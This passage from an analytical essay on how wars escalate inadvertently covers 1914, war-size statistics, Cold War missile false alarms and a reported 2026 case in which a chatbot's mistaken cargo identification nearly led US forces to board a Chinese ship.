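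Two critics in the same exchange, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, put more of the blame on Germany. Copeland argues that its leaders preferred a continental war to a local one because they wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. On his account, the order in which the armies mobilised therefore hardly matters. Trachtenberg finds similar thinking in Paris. On 6 August, after the war had begun, President Raymond Poincaré feared that Germany might accept American mediation and so remain as powerful as before. Jervis, who introduces the exchange, is confident that historians will never settle the matter.

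If Copeland is right, the First World War was deliberate, and mobilization timetables affected little more than its date. On Trachtenberg's account, it was closer to inadvertent escalation. The war was not accidental on either account, but in both, alliances and war plans spread a Balkan dispute as far as Belgium.

The case for caution about automatic responses rests on Bethmann's change of mind. German intelligence had detected some of Russia's secret preparations before 29 July. If a machine had started the German mobilisation at the first sign of them, German troops might have been heading west before he tried to stop the war. He failed anyway, so slower schedules would have given diplomacy a better chance of success but not guaranteed it.

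### Why earlier crises had passed

Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and France and Russia since 1894, but Balkan crises in 1908–9 and 1912–13 had not led to a general war. The moderator of a historians' discussion in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) observed that recent historians have called the war improbable and stressed the stability of the international system. The alliances alone therefore can't explain why the assassination had such large consequences.

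The political scientist William Thompson argued in 2003 that several rivalries had to converge before the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand could lead to a general war. Austria-Hungary was at odds with Serbia and Russia, Germany with Russia and France, and Britain with Germany. By 1914 these rivalries had become so entangled that a clash in one affected the others. Had the assassination happened when fewer of them were tense, it might have led to a local war or to none.

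Russian politics gives his argument some support. Russia's ties to the Balkans were old, but the people deciding how to act on them changed in the years before the war. Until his assassination in 1911, Prime Minister Pyotr Stolypin insisted that Russia was in no position to fight. His successor, Vladimir Kokovtsov, agreed but had less authority, and the Tsar dismissed him early in 1914. By that July, according to Trachtenberg, avoiding war was no longer the government's main priority.

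If Thompson is right, peace is fragile only for a limited period. An incident before the rivalries converge, or after they ease, would do much less damage. Such a period is hard to recognise in advance, although it is easy to see afterwards which rivalries mattered.

### Models of spreading war

A short calculation shows why connections can matter so much. Suppose each state that enters a war draws in R others on average. If R is below 1, the expected number of states in the war, counting the first, is

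1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each state in a crisis draws in R others on average, and R is below 1, a crisis that starts in one state will involve an average of 1/(1 − R) states in total. When every state has five partners, each with a 10 per cent chance of joining, R is 0.5 and the average total is 2 states. With nine such partners, R is 0.9 and the total rises to 10. But if the extra ties halve each partner's chance of joining, R is only 0.45, and the denser network is slightly safer than the one with five partners.

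In a 2013 article on globally networked risks, Dirk Helbing, a physicist who studies social systems, argued that strongly connected systems can become uncontrollable even when the people running them are skilled, well informed and doing their best. He recommended looser connections and barriers that can stop a failure from spreading. His argument covers systems as different as finance and power supply, so it gives a reason to look for cascades in international politics, but it does not provide a measure of R for war.

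The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman built a simulation in which wars spread without alliances. In *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman, 2001), 900 small states start on a square grid. Each state divides its forces among its borders and tends to attack a neighbour when its forces on their shared border are about 2.2 times as strong as the neighbour's. Winners absorb territory and draw resources from it. After 500 rounds, 66 larger states remain, and their borders are mostly peaceful because few states have enough local superiority to attack.

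As a new military technology slowly spreads, each state that adopts it needs 10 per cent less superiority to attack, so being about twice as strong as its neighbour is enough. Most of the resulting wars stay small, but some spread a long way. Fighting on one border weakens a state on its other borders, and every conquest makes the winner stronger, so neighbours that used to balance each other no longer do.

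Cederman compares the spread of a local crisis to slides on a sandpile. Grains fall on the pile one by one, and most move only a few others, but occasionally one starts a slide across the whole pile. That grain is no heavier than the rest, because the size of the slide depends on how steep the pile has become where the grain lands.

In one run, Cederman lists 21 wars and measures the size of each by adding up the number of pairs of states fighting in each round. The median war had a size of 9 and the largest 881. Two wars accounted for 70 per cent of all the fighting.

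In the simulations, larger technological shocks produced a greater share of large wars. When the technology lowered the threshold for attack by 5 per cent, wars above a given size were about 5.6 times as common as wars above ten times that size. When it lowered the threshold by 15 per cent, they were only 2.6 times as common. The published version, *Modeling the Size of Wars* (Cederman, 2003), attributes the pattern to technological change and its effect on decisions to fight. The simulated states have no diplomats and attack whenever they are strong enough, so the danger comes from technology that favours attackers, not from new technology in general.

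### What war sizes say about triggers

Cederman wanted to explain a pattern that Richardson found in real conflicts. Richardson sorted deadly conflicts between 1820 and 1945, including civil ones, by the number of deaths. He counted 188 with about 1,000 deaths, 63 with about 10,000, 24 with about 100,000 and 5 with about a million. The two world wars made up the top group, with about 10 million. This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve.

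More recent data on wars between states show the same pattern. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, report a median of 7,900 battle deaths since 1823 and more than 16 million for the Second World War. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, their fitted curve makes the chance of exceeding x deaths

P(X > x) = (7,061/x)^0.53

About 30 per cent of these wars should therefore exceed 70,000 deaths, and about 2.6 per cent should exceed 7 million.

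With such a distribution, the average size of a war never stabilises, because one enormous war can outweigh all the earlier ones. Long quiet periods can also occur by chance. Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) warns that this makes it hard to tell a real trend towards peace from a lull. In 2018 he calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically clear change.

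Cederman himself disagrees with those who take the distribution as proof that world politics resembles a sandpile, always ready for a trigger. Other processes can produce the same curve, and Clauset and colleagues describe one, escalation. They find that a war's annual battle deaths are about as likely to rise tenfold or even hundredfold from one year to the next as to fall by the same factor. Two tenfold rises in a row turn a war that kills 1,000 people a year into one that kills 100,000. Simulations with such jumps reproduce the observed sizes of wars, while those without escalation produce too few large ones.

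This suggests that the size of a war depends heavily on what happens after it starts. A government can't assume that a minor incident would lead only to a minor war. But the data provide little evidence about how a flash war might unfold, since they consist of yearly totals and include only 18 wars between states that lasted more than a year.

The distribution of war sizes also cannot show how likely an incident is to start a war, because it covers only wars and leaves out the border clashes and assassinations that did not lead to one. It could be the same whether one incident in ten led to war or one in ten thousand did.

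### When trade holds a network together

Jackson and Nei reach a more hopeful conclusion about connections. They ask which networks of alliances would last if governments formed and dropped alliances in their own interest. They call a network "war-stable" if nobody can successfully attack any country, no new alliance would make such an attack possible, and every existing alliance is necessary to protect its members.

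Suppose three countries, A, B and C, are equally strong, and attackers need more than 1.5 times the defenders' strength to win. Two countries together can then beat the third.

| Alliances | Why the network fails |
|---|---|
| None | Any two countries could ally and defeat the third |
| A with B | A and B can defeat C |
| A with B, and B with C | B and C can defeat A, whose only ally has turned on it |
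| All three pairs | Any two can defeat the third, whose allies are both attacking it |

If attackers needed more than twice the defenders' strength, no pair could win, but then alliances would serve no purpose and the countries would drop them all. Jackson and Nei prove that without trade, no network with alliances is war-stable, however the countries differ in strength.

Trade can hold a network of alliances together if it is worth more to each partner than a share of a conquered country. Suppose each alliance allows trade worth 2 to each partner, and a conquered country is worth 3, or 1.5 to each of two attackers. If all three countries are allied, any two could still defeat the third, but each attacker would lose 2 in trade to gain 1.5. No country would want to leave an alliance either, because it would also lose 2.

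The history since 1950 fits this account. Between 1816 and 1950, a country had 2.5 alliances on average, and each alliance had about a 70 per cent chance of surviving the next five years. After 1950, the average rose to 10.5 alliances, and the chance of surviving five years rose to 95 per cent. Wars per pair of countries fell by more than 90 per cent between the periods 1820–1959 and 1960–2000. The rate only halved when threats and clashes short of war are included, which suggests that incidents continued but fewer of them grew into wars.

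Some of the fall in wars comes from Jackson and Nei's choice to count wars per pair of countries. The number of countries grew from 23 in 1816 to 192 in 2003, which added many pairs that are too far apart to fight. Wars per country fell by only about two-thirds. Clauset, who uses the total number of wars and their absolute size, finds that chance could explain any changes. Nuclear weapons spread in the same period as trade, so they could also explain the fall. Jackson and Nei reply that nuclear weapons alone would have made alliances unnecessary, yet alliances multiplied. But a country without nuclear weapons may want an ally that has them, whether or not the two trade.

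The years before 1914 are hard to reconcile with the theory that trade prevents war, because trade per person grew by more than a third in each decade from 1881 to 1913. Jackson and Nei say that trade ties were not yet strong enough to prevent the war, but they don't specify in advance how strong the ties would have to be. Their theory also assumes that attackers fight for profit, but a government that expects an attack within days has much less reason to protect its trade, since it expects to lose it anyway. Trade may therefore do more to prevent disputes than to stop a crisis in which both sides are already afraid.

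### Shared computer networks

Damage from a conflict can spread through computer networks to countries that are not involved in it. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments later attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk. None of the affected countries went to war over it, so this kind of damage can cross borders without drawing more countries into the fighting.

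The worry about military AI is that shared data could also spread a false belief. In *The Politics of Speed* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala describes a version of the flash-war loop that starts with a forecast of aggression instead of a detected act. He argues that even a small data error could spread this way, but gives no example of this happening between states.

Shared data can also make allies too confident. Suppose three allies each run a warning program with a 5 per cent chance of misreading a harmless exercise as an attack. If the programs' errors are independent, all three will misread the same exercise about once in 8,000 times. If they all rely on the same faulty satellite feed, all three may be wrong once in 20 times. An official who sees three matching warnings could easily mistake one error for strong confirmation. Allies who keep separate sensors and compare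 the results would still benefit from sharing data, with less of this risk.

### False information in a crisis

Newspapers connected governments and the public long before social media. In June 1914 a Russian newspaper published "Russia is Ready, France Must Be Also", an article inspired by Russia's war minister that caused a stir in Germany. The press pushed Russian leaders to support the Slavs in the Balkans, while the French and Russian governments used bribes to influence French newspapers. Politicians therefore helped create the public opinion that later limited their choices.

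In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, applies Barry Posen's work on inadvertent escalation to AI. Posen attributes such escalation to the security dilemma, offensive military plans and the confusion of war. Johnson thinks AI makes the confusion worse by giving more people the means to deceive. During a crisis between nuclear rivals, a third party could spread false reports of troop movements, missile launches or even a nuclear explosion.

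A fake video can escalate a crisis without fooling the intelligence services. Suppose a synthetic video appears to show soldiers executing prisoners. Officials may suspect within an hour that it is false, but by then millions of people have seen it and opposition politicians are demanding retaliation. The accused government's denial persuades few people on the other side. If their leader publicly threatens the accused government to satisfy them, that government has to respond even though the video is fake.

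Public anger can also make a settlement impossible. In the earlier bargaining example, each state would accept as little as 0.4 of the territory to avoid a war. If voters in each state would remove a leader who accepted less than 0.55, no division would satisfy both leaders, even though neither army had become stronger and war would be no less destructive. Public threats can also deter a rival, as Johnson notes, but only if the rival can still back down.

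Johnson's main case is the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan. A terrorist attack in Kashmir killed about 40 Indian paramilitary police, and a militant group based in Pakistan claimed responsibility. False information then spread on social media during a heated Indian election campaign. Johnson argues that it inflamed emotions and political rhetoric, which led India to retaliate against Pakistan. But the attack gave the Indian government a strong motive to retaliate even without the false posts, and Johnson doesn't show how much they added. He acknowledges that the effect of these techniques in a nuclear crisis is untested.

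India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. During the fighting, Indian television channels falsely reported a naval attack on the port of Karachi, and a manipulated video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Despite widespread false reports, the governments agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May, four days into the fighting. The ceasefire came too soon to show what would have happened if the rumours had continued to spread for weeks.

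## False warnings of attack

A false report from a missile-warning system goes straight to the officers who prepare nuclear forces, whereas a rumour in a crisis has to pass through newspapers, crowds and politicians before it affects a government's decisions. The officers have only minutes to reject the false report.

### From the sensor to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the best public description of such a system. American officers were meant to recognise a Soviet attack first from satellites, which would detect the heat of burning rocket motors, and some minutes later from ground radars, which would pick up the missiles themselves. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so whatever causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

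NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, received the data and sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and two centres that served the Pentagon. All three also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so their officers could check NORAD's analysis. They assessed any doubtful signal by conference call.

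| Type of call | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference | Duty officers | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers too, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | The president and all senior officials | None |

A missile from a Soviet silo would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, took the warning call. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted moment of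 impact passed.

### A test on the live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Jimmy Carter in a secret memo that a simulated attack had got into the live warning display. The memo has since been declassified as part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

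According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), engineers were testing software on NORAD's computers when the simulation somehow crossed over to the operational screens. NORAD could never reproduce the fault. It had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused the money. Newspapers mistakenly blamed someone at NORAD for loading the wrong training tape.

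Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off before the alarm ended. The president was not on board. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event and had the records, though he also wanted to reassure Carter that the system worked.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

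NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980 a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Officers at NORAD could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents, which differ on some details.

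| Time (a.m.) | What the screens showed | What officers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | |
| 2.27 | | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| About 2.29 | SAC: nothing | Crews stop the engines but stay on board |
| 2.31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2.37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2.39 | | Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
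| 2.49 | | Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2.51 | | The Pacific Command's flying command post takes off |
| 2.58 | | SAC ends its alert |

Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different posts showed different attacks. One screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the second, more serious conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But that type of conference triggered its own precautions, including the takeoff of the airborne command post.

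On 6 June NORAD restored the faulty computer arrangement to find the error, and the error returned. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the conference call had ended. Podvig finds this hard to justify, since everyone knew by then that the system was producing false messages.

The duty officer at Strategic Air Command (SAC) had standing orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. The response was in effect automatic, although a person carried it out and it could be reversed. Later orders required him, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with the sensor data first.

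The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war, but GAO, the congressional auditor, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' conclusion is easier to defend, because nobody had moved towards ordering a launch, though one official may have come close to recommending one. Robert Gates writes in a memoir that Odom called Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, one night to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other systems showed no missiles.

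The National Security Archive dated this call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The numbers fit June better, and Odom wrote that he had listened to the Pentagon's conference that night. If the call came in June, officers at the command posts already thought the warning was false, or were about to, while Brzezinski was still preparing for nuclear war.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

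Petrov was unusually well placed to doubt the Soviet satellites. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the programs of Oko, the satellite warning system. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the Soviet Union had put Oko into service in late 1982 although it was not fully ready. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, while Petrov was on duty, Oko reported one American missile and then four more. The usual explanation is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

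Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and he did not trust the satellites. According to Physics Today, ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

The evidence does not show that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war, as the popular version claims. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching their missiles. But Petrov could not launch anything, and the computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically. At least three higher command centres would have assessed it before the political leaders did. Soviet plans at the time also relied on absorbing an attack and retaliating afterwards, so a warning should have led at most to a preliminary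 order making retaliation possible.

Frightened leaders might not have followed their plans. Blair thought that, with only a couple of minutes to decide, they would have retaliated. They were certainly afraid of a surprise attack. From 1981 the KGB's main objective was not to miss preparations for one, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov, published by the National Security Archive (2018). By 1983 Andropov was leading the country. Petrov's report mattered because it kept a false alarm from reaching people inclined to believe it, but nobody knows what they would have done without his report.

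### How far to believe an alarm

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If p is the chance of an attack that day before the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule gives the chance afterwards:

P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p))

If a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one, the meaning of an alarm depends on how likely an attack is. In peacetime, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a million. A million such days would bring about one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean a real attack only about 0.1 per cent of the time. In a severe crisis, the daily chance might be one in 1,000. A million such days would bring 990 detected attacks and 999 false alarms, so an alarm would mean a real attack about 50 per cent of the time. The same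 detector fault that officers could safely ignore in peacetime could therefore trigger a war in a crisis.

A second sensor changes the result a great deal. The figures in the table are for a second sensor that is as good as the first and whose errors are independent of the first sensor's.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | One alarm | One alarm, second sensor silent | Two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
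| One in a million | 0.1% | 0.001% | 50% |
| One in 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 99.9% |

In 1979, 1980 and 1983 the other sensors detected no attack, so officers had good reason to doubt the warnings even though relations between the superpowers were poor. The highest chance of attack in that column is only 1 per cent. But a leader who expects that an attack would destroy most of his missiles on the ground might find even that chance hard to ignore.

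The number of missiles an alarm shows also matters. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms often look like that, then even during a crisis, an alarm showing five missiles would mean only about a 1 per cent chance of attack. Petrov's reasoning was sound for an enemy that would attack with everything it had, but it would be less reliable against a country with only a few missiles, or one that might start with a small strike on command posts.

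Nobody can measure p, so officials have to guess it, and fear can raise their guess even if the danger has not grown. In the waiting game described earlier, a state could tolerate up to a one-in-three chance of being attacked. With this detector, a state that already puts the daily chance of attack above about one in 2,000 would pass that threshold after a single unconfirmed alarm. An official who ignores p and remembers only that the detector is 99 per cent reliable would believe the alarm even when an attack was very unlikely.

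### When a precaution looks like preparation

SAC started its bombers' engines so that the planes could escape an attack. A Soviet officer who saw this could not have known whether the crews were preparing to escape or to strike. If he thought engine starts were 100 times as likely on the eve of an attack as on an ordinary night, his estimate of the chance of attack would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. A false alarm on his own side would then make an attack seem about 9 per cent likely instead of 0.1 per cent. If he put Soviet forces on alert, the Americans would also have evidence of a possible attack.

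Reporters asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether a false alarm could cause a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, an official replied only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Brezhnev seems to have been reacting to newspaper reports, and there is no sign that Soviet forces went on alert in response to any of these false alarms. A chain reaction is therefore plausible but undocumented. The nearest case is from November 1983. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the Soviet Union put nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany on 24-hour alert during a NATO exercise. The exercise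 prompted that alert, rather than a machine failure.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that there is little slack between parts and one failure quickly leads to the next. Adding safeguards may not help, because each safeguard is another part that can fail. In June 1980, for example, the false warning came from a message meant to check that the lines worked, and the call meant to end the confusion caused a plane to take off.

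The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He thought the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the Soviet Union conducted 50 to 60 test launches a year. At that rate, the chance of one beginning during a particular 33-minute alarm is about one in 300. Such coincidences would be more likely if both sides' forces were on alert and watching each other, because exercises, dispersals and extra flights all produce signals that someone has to interpret.

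### The case for reliable organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley came to a more hopeful view by studying organisations that seldom fail, such as aircraft carriers and air-traffic control centres. These high-reliability theorists found that the organisations put safety first, keep independent backups, train constantly, and let junior staff stop an operation that looks wrong. La Porte objected that Sagan had oversimplified their position. They had described how some organisations avoid accidents for long periods, but had not claimed accidents were impossible.

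The false alarms give them some support. Separate sensors exposed every error, and officers acted on those sensor readings. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, so it had apparently learned something from the false alarm the previous November. Brown concluded after the first alarm that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way".

Sagan replied that officials had learned too little, because they blamed a chip or a tape and left the design of the system alone. The chip may not explain all the numbers that appeared on the screens. Podvig points out that it should have produced only 2s and zeros, but one screen showed 6 missiles, and another had shown 9,000 a week earlier. Brown also told Carter that the chip did not fail again when tested.

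The comparison with aircraft carriers is weakest on practice. A carrier crew lands aircraft every day and soon finds out whether it has made a mistake. Warning officers also practised daily, on thousands of signals a year, but only at dismissing false or harmless alarms. Nobody could tell from their record whether they would recognise a real attack, or how they would treat a false alarm during a war scare.

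### What AI would change

Better pattern recognition could reduce false alarms. Satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also pick up other sources of heat. Software that distinguished launches from these other sources more accurately might have prevented the 1983 alarm. It would not have helped in November 1979 or June 1980, when the sensors worked correctly and the error arose in the computers that passed on their data.

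Fewer false alarms would also make each alarm more convincing. If AI cut the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from one day in 1,000 to one in 10,000, an alarm in a crisis would mean a 91 per cent chance of attack instead of 50 per cent. That is an improvement if the new rate is real. If officers believe in the new rate but the true rate is still one in 1,000, they will think an attack is 91 per cent likely when the probability is still 50 per cent.

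It would take years to find out which is the case. Even if the true rate were still one in 1,000, a new system would have about a 69 per cent chance of getting through its first year without a false alarm, and about a 5 per cent chance of getting through its first eight. Its ability to catch attacks is even harder to test, because there have been no nuclear missile attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that developers would have to train such a system on simulated data, which raises the risk of flaws. About 300 simulated attacks without a miss would support a claim that the system catches 99 per cent of attacks, but only attacks like the ones its designers had imagined. Test launches provide real data on single missiles, but not on a mass attack or an enemy trying to deceive the sensors.

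Unfamiliar inputs can also cause false warnings. The programmers of Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellite system, had evidently not prepared it for the sunlight reflections that set off its false alarm in September 1983. A system that learns from examples may also give a wrong answer with high confidence when it meets something absent from its training data. An adversary or a third party could deliberately search for such inputs.

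The most serious problem may be that one country's own sensors come to share errors, like the allies who all relied on one satellite feed. With independent sensors like those in the table, two false alarms would coincide on about one day in a million. If the same AI model, or two models trained on the same simulations, interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, and one false alarm in ten affected both, a double false alarm would occur on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. In peacetime, a double alarm would then indicate a real attack about 1 per cent of the time, but officers who still thought the sensors were independent would put the chance at 50 per cent. No published test shows how often warning systems would share errors, so one in ten is only an illustration. The remedy is to let officers see the raw data from each sensor separately, as they could in 1980.

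Seeing the raw data may not be enough to stop people from trusting a false warning. Podvig observes that the officers of June 1980 gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers even though the sensor data contradicted it. He asks what they would have done with a sophisticated assessment produced by AI. Telephoning NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion. Experimental evidence supports this worry. In research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not point out, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

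*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that automation bias should be worst when a technology is new and people overrate it. Later they may trust it too little and ignore a good system that could have exposed a false warning. Training and experience can reduce both errors. The article also gives reasons to expect caution, since armed forces test their systems strictly and leaders dislike giving up control over nuclear weapons. It notes that there is hardly any evidence yet of how states will use AI in their nuclear systems.

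Its main prediction is that states confident they could retaliate after an attack will take fewer risks with AI, while those that feel vulnerable, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, will be more tempted to take them. If so, the first countries to use AI in warning systems would be those where leaders have the least time to check an alarm and waiting is most dangerous.

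## AI errors and unordered actions that reach other states

The false missile alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 each ended inside one country's command posts. In 2026, errors by AI systems affected other countries when they sent American forces towards a Chinese ship and led AI agents to enter a foreign government's computers.

### A Chinese ship in the Middle East

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

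According to a summary by Ynetnews, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intelligence from intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

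Commanders believed the report. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to two of the four sources in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

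CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The ship's name and the exact date of the incident are not public. Some retellings wrongly date the incident to 26 September, eight days after CNN published its story.

The US government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters in Hawaii, where the intelligence about the manifest came from, did not answer CNN's questions. A defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" and is committed to verifying intelligence rigorously.

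Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. Their letter is weak confirmation of the incident because, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, it cites public reports of the aborted operation and adds no details. In October, NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026) still relied on CNN alone. The many articles about the incident therefore rest on one investigation with four anonymous sources.

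### Where the checks failed

Several people could have caught the mistake before aircraft took off.

| Step | Check that could have caught the error | What happened, on CNN's account |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst compares the answer with the original intelligence | The analyst accepted the answer |
| AI writes up the finding | The report warns readers that a chatbot made the identification | Readers took it for ordinary intelligence |
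| The report circulates | A second analyst reviews the evidence | Nobody caught the error |
| Forces prepare to board | Commanders ask for the evidence before committing forces | Aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready |
| The operation is about to start | Officials examine the underlying intelligence | They found the error and stopped the operation |

The second step may have done more damage than the first. A person reading a chatbot's answer on a screen has some reason to be careful with it, but someone who receives a standard intelligence report assumes that an analyst has checked it. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) calls this a kind of authority laundering. As far as anyone has reported, the second use of AI added no new error, but it removed the clues that might have led a reader to check for errors.

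An analyst asked the question and sent out the report, officers planned the boarding, and officials stopped it, so the operation would have satisfied any rule that only required a human to take part in each decision. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence services use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions, and that no single set of rules governs how to verify the tools' output.

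A defender of the system could reply that the check just before an armed boarding is the most important one, and that it worked. How reassuring this is depends on why the officials looked. If they routinely examine the evidence before every boarding, the military has a dependable last barrier against such errors. If somebody merely happened to become suspicious, the outcome was as lucky as Arkhipov's presence on the Soviet submarine in 1962. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on which checks the report had gone through earlier.

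Commanders also had reason to doubt the chatbot's report even if they knew nothing about AI, because very few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. Most reports of such a cargo could therefore be wrong even if the chatbot seldom made mistakes, just as a peacetime missile alarm is almost certainly false even if the detector is good. Intelligence officers normally guard against such errors by looking for a second, independent source. But the chatbot's answer drew on both public and secret material, so it could look as if two sources had agreed when only the chatbot had connected them.

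Even rare errors can add up when a system is widely used. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. If one in every million prompts produced a falsehood serious enough to set off an operation, 20 million prompts would produce 20 such falsehoods. A final check that caught 95 per cent of them would still miss one. Both rates are invented, and nobody knows whether the analyst used this service. But one of CNN's sources said that the incident with the ship was not an isolated case.

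### What China might have done

Nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding, but according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, it would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. A war would have required further steps, such as crew deaths or the arrival of a Chinese warship, followed by decisions in Beijing and Washington to keep fighting. The claim that the report almost started a war is one anonymous person's judgement about all these steps.

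The United States had made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed the ship for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found no such chemicals. China was furious, but neither side fired a shot. This suggests that false intelligence about a ship need not lead to violence. But the two governments had weeks to negotiate over the *Yinhe*, whereas in 2026 the military had aircraft in the air before anybody found the mistake.

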